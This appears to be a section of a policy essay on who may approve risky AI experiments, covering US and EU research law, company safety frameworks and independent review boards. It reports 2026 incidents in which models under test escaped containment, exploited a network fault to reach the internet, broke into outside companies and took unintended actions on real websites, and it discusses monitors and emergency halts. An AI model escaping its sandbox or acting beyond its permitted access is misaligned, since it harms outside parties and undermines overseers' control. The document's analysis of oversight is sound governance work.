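Some hypotheses about how a chatbot affects people over time are hard to test with safer designs. Suppose that reduced safety training makes a chatbot's users gradually less willing to see a doctor. The harm might appear after six months, even if no single answer looked dangerous. Past conversations with a different model could not reveal this effect. Simulated users cannot show actual harm to health, and volunteers who spend an afternoon answering questions about an invented patient do not have time to form a habit.

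The model may change too. People learn and share the phrasings that get the answers they want. Developers may then train the model on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update, and this can encourage the behaviour that users liked. Researchers can simulate parts of this loop, but they would have to guess how people respond at each stage, which may be what they are trying to discover.

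This argument supports studying real use more strongly than it supports giving people a less safe model. Many people already use ordinary chatbots for months, so a developer could follow consenting users of arm A, or compare two versions that it could responsibly release. Arm B would be necessary only if the hypothesis were about reduced safety training itself and the acceptable versions were too similar to show its effect.

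A developer could test whether safer designs are adequate by using them to forecast the effects of an ordinary update over six months. It would record the forecasts before the release, then compare them with what happened to users who had agreed to be followed. If the forecasts repeatedly missed large effects, even after researchers had corrected known faults in the simulations, that would be good evidence that some questions need real exposure. One bad forecast would not be enough, because the cause may be fixable, as it was with OpenAI's 21-fold error.

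The developer would also need reason to think that the riskier study would detect the effect. A six-month trial that recorded only ratings and usage could miss a drop in doctor visits, just as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update missed the sycophancy.

Slow harms also make a stopping rule less useful, because by the time the first cases appear, everyone who joined at the start has had months of exposure. If a long trial of arm B is needed, the next-safest design therefore uses informed volunteers who agree to regular health checks. To justify using uninformed customers instead, the developer would have to show that volunteers' knowledge of the trial distorts the result. Over six months, volunteers may come to use the chatbot much as anyone else would, so keeping people uninformed could add little information.

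## Who may approve such an experiment

If a US developer decided that only a long trial of arm B, the model with reduced safety training, would answer its question, its own managers could usually approve the trial. The research codes would forbid it without informed volunteers, but most don't legally bind private companies.

### Why US research rules usually miss companies

About 20 federal departments and agencies share one set of rules on research with people, called the Common Rule. It applies to studies that those agencies conduct or fund. A university that accepts federal research money must promise to follow it, and many universities review their privately funded studies in the same way. A company that tests its own model with its own money usually hasn't made that promise.

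Facebook's study of emotional contagion fell into this gap even though it had university authors. Cornell's ethics committee decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later noted in an expression of concern that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

The definition of research creates another gap. The Common Rule covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a developer could argue that it ran arm B only to decide what to release and that the rule therefore does not apply.

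Federal funding would have a limited effect, because sealed and contained tests (grades 1 and 2) normally have no human subjects. A company that an agent attacks doesn't count as a human subject. Only a public trial (grade 4) clearly has human subjects, and a developer would probably pay for that itself.

Other laws cover part of the gap. Food and Drug Administration rules apply to clinical tests of medical products regardless of who funds them, so they could cover a chatbot sold as a medical device, though usually not a general assistant. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the Common Rule. The US government can withhold funding for research on dangerous pathogens until an independent body has cleared the project, but large AI companies depend much less on federal grants than pathogen researchers do.

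### What the EU AI Act excludes

The EU's AI Act applies to companies regardless of who funds their work, but it exempts most research. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Arm C, the model with a planted fault, would qualify if its developer never used it for anything else. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. This exclusion would cover laboratory work on arms A and B, even if one of them later became a product.

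Both exclusions have limits. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by using it itself. On one reading, a developer loses the protection of Article 2(8) once its staff start using a model for everyday work, even if the public never sees it. Under the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a product that comes out of excluded research must still comply with the law.

The most important limit for experiments that lower safeguards is the last sentence of Article 2(8), as quoted by the legal database ETO Agora: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The trial must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

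Article 60 requires the developer to send a plan for these trials to a national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the approval is automatic, unless national law rules that out. A trial may last six months and be extended once for another six. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable under existing law for any damage.

Participants must also give informed consent beforehand. *Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the information they receive to be concise, clear and relevant, and the developer must give each participant a dated copy of the consent. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that real-world tests need such guarantees because they can affect individuals.

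These rules would largely meet the conditions of research ethics, but they would rarely apply to a chatbot. *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits them to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls certain regulated products. A new *Article 60a* lets EU countries allow similar tests of another group of regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. A general assistant that sometimes gives medical advice usually belongs to neither group.

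A public trial of arm B on a general assistant would therefore not qualify for the research exclusion, but it would usually not trigger the consent rules either. The developer would probably have placed the model on the market, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, but none of these duties requires asking users whether they want to take part in an experiment.

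Article 61 also protects only the people who take part, so it gives third parties no right to refuse.

### Whether the Commission can act on the 2026 break-ins

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had begun to enforce the Act by requesting information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One security question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

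Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

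Scannell's argument about the words "put into service" is more convincing, because they describe something a company does deliberately. In *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission also tells companies that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks from the models' development. Article 2(8) exempts only work done before release, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. If it was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion may not cover what OpenAI did with it. This argument is weaker for the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

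The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

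A fine would give developers a reason to take containment seriously, but it would come after the harm. Even under the Commission's interpretation, a developer would not need anyone's approval before running a test.

### Rules the companies have set for themselves

The developer usually decides whether to approve such an experiment. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The committee has some distance from the people who run the experiments, but the leaders make the decision.

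OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out. Outsiders test the most capable models later, before public release. Most safeguard-lowering experiments would therefore happen before any outsider looked at the model.

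OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. A written case is useful even when the company approves it itself, because outsiders can later compare what the company expected with what happened.

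OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central emergency system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also if the system itself fails. But the decision can take far longer than the halt. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitor detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This is a better rule because staff who want a result don't have to decide whether to give it up.

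Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In effect, it stopped its own grade 3 evaluations. In August it had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Anthropic then asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

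- Check before every evaluation that the test environment has no internet access.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often go out of bounds when it isn't.
- Give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside its limits.

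Each practice addresses a mistake that contributed to at least one of the 2026 incidents, so together the practices would probably have prevented some of those incidents. They don't require testers to ask whether the knowledge gained justifies the risk. Anthropic and the outside tester also decide together when to make an exception and allow an evaluation internet access.

Internal review can fail, as it has at Anthropic. The company's monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so models kept training in the flawed environments. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

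Companies can also write rules that leave out the riskiest models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. It applies to publicly released models and to some risks from internal use, so a research model under test would mostly fall outside it.

### Unprotected models and the White House accord

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warned at a Washington briefing in late September that companies often run their most powerful models internally before much safety testing and without key safeguards. Chan called this "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents but did not name a case (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also argued that published safety tests may not reflect how companies actually use the models.

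Chan's warning is most serious if companies leave safeguards off during ordinary internal work as well as in tests, because ordinary work has no experimental design or stopping rule. OpenAI's November rules partly address this concern. The company says it now monitors all internal use that involves tools and applies the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse to its staff's models as to its public ones, but outsiders still cannot verify this.

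Under the voluntary White House accord they signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, such as those on testing containment. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit of general controls does not settle whether a particular experiment should go ahead.

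### Proposals for independent review

One proposal is to create a review board for AI experiments, modelled on the committees that review research on people. The reviewers could be a regulator, outside consultants or a team inside the company, and the scheme could be voluntary. The board would mainly serve to protect the models, in case they have interests that count morally, and to make people more credible if they ever need to bargain with an AI system. It might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, say 1%, or ask researchers to watch for signs of distress.

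Such a board would do little for users and bystanders unless somebody widened its task. However, one rule under consideration, a ban on lying to models about whether they are acting in the real world, might incidentally help them. A board that checked such statements could have caught Anthropic's mistake in telling its models that they had no internet access. A strict ban would also interfere with the many simulated tests that depend on the model believing the setting is real.

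Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply for certain grants to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments on the proposal and can ask for changes. The researchers receive the money only when the panel is satisfied. The review covers long-range effects that US ethics committees are supposed to leave out, such as criminals using published results.

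*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports on the first year of a panel that reviewed 41 proposals to an AI funding programme. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. This suggests that researchers can tolerate an extra review and that it sometimes changes what they do. The results don't show that any project became safer, and researchers who depend on a grant have a reason not to criticise its conditions.

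The Stanford model works because the university controls the money. A large developer pays for its own experiments, so a panel would need another source of power over it. For outside researchers, that power could come from control of access to the developer's models. Anthropic already sets conditions for organisations that test its unreleased models and could add approval by an independent panel, but no outsider has similar control over the access of Anthropic's own staff.

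Academic conferences can decide whether to publish a paper, but they see it only after the experiment is over. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and the organisers can ask for changes or, in serious cases, reject it. The prospect of rejection may discourage researchers who care about publication, but it has little effect on a company that never planned to publish.

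The table compares these schemes with the arrangements that already exist. The ratings are judgements.

| Reviewer | When it acts | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Protection for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety group | Before and during a test | Low | Hours or days | Strong on the model, weaker on ethics | Whatever the company decides |
| Auditor under the White House accord | At intervals | Moderate; the company pays | Need not delay single tests | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on the same standards |
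| University-style ethics committee | Before a study | Fairly high | Days for expedited review, often months for a full one | Weak on containment | Reports of unexpected problems, but no duty to compensate |
| Proposed board for AI experiments | Before a test | From low (in-house) to high (regulator) | Meant to be quick | Strong on models | None so far |
| Stanford-style panel | Before funding | Moderate; reviewers share an employer with applicants | Follows the grant timetable | Broad | Can ask for a plan |
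| Conference reviewers | After the work | High | No delay to the experiment | Varies | None |
| National authority under Article 60 | Before a real-world test | High | Often 30 days at most | Stronger on products than on AI agents | Incident reports and liability for damage |

No scheme does well on every criterion, but a developer could combine some of them. For a contained hacking test, a security team from another organisation could check the containment while an ethics panel considered whether the result would be worth the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. Such evaluations check whether a finished model is safe to release, so they come too late to protect anyone from an experiment run while the model is being developed.

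### Warning and compensating people outside the test

The codes and company rules barely address what a developer owes a stranger after a test goes wrong. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it did harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. That is better than leaving the choice to the team responsible, but the company still decides what is appropriate to disclose.

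Under EU privacy law, the main duty to report a breach falls on the organisation responsible for the personal data, which must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it. If an AI agent breaks into a company, that duty falls on the company, which may not know about the break-in, as was the case with two of Anthropic's victims.

A similar deadline for AI developers would help, but not if the clock started only when the developer noticed the problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of tracing the attack to its own agents, so it would have met a 72-hour deadline even though the break-in had begun nine days earlier. A stricter rule could also limit the time for finding an incident by requiring developers to search the records of any test with reduced safeguards within, say, two days of each run.

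Compensation is even less certain. US rules for riskier studies require researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available, but not to provide any. An outsider has to sue, which means finding out who caused the damage and proving that the developer is legally responsible. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Computer crime laws often depend on intent, which is a problem when no person meant the agent to attack anyone.

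A developer could avoid this problem by promising before the test to pay for any damage its agent does, whether or not the developer was careless. It could buy insurance to back the promise. The insurer would want an accurate estimate of the risk because it would have to pay the claims, so its price would be a useful outside check on the developer's optimism. The first prices would be rough guesses because so few incidents are on record. Money would also do much less for someone who had followed dangerous medical advice, for the reasons that trouble contractualists.

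### The cost of waiting for approval

Outside review can correct a developer's judgement because the reviewers don't gain from the experiment. Häggström's worries about commercial pressure and overconfidence apply much less to them. But reviewers may reject too many experiments, because the public will blame them if an experiment they approved hurts someone, while hardly anyone will notice a fault that went undiscovered because they rejected an experiment.

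Delaying an experiment can also lead to harm, and the amount depends on how quickly the experiment's benefits would arrive. Suppose a test would spare 300 people serious harm, spread evenly over the following year. With a four-week review, about 23 of them would be harmed (300 × 4/52). If the benefit were spread over ten years, the same delay would leave about two people harmed. The review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than that by stopping or improving the experiment.

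Review can prevent almost no harm to outsiders from a sealed test, so even a short delay is hard to justify. For a public trial expected to hurt ten users, a four-week review that led to a safer design would be worth the delay if the trial's benefits were ten years away, but not if they all arrived within a year. Supporters who defend an experiment by its distant benefits therefore have weak grounds for objecting to a few weeks' delay. Their objection is stronger when the result would decide whether a company releases a model next month.

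Accidents can also delay safety work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused many training and evaluation jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Checking the containment well beforehand might have taken less time than these repairs.

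Reviewers could reduce the delay by approving a type of experiment once instead of each run. A laboratory planting faults in small models that have no access to tools could get permission for a year and report its experiments at the end. For an urgent test with more exposure, two reviewers on call could give provisional approval within a day or two, provided the test stayed small and stopped automatically if the model exceeded its limits. The full panel would then review the early results before the laboratory expanded the test.
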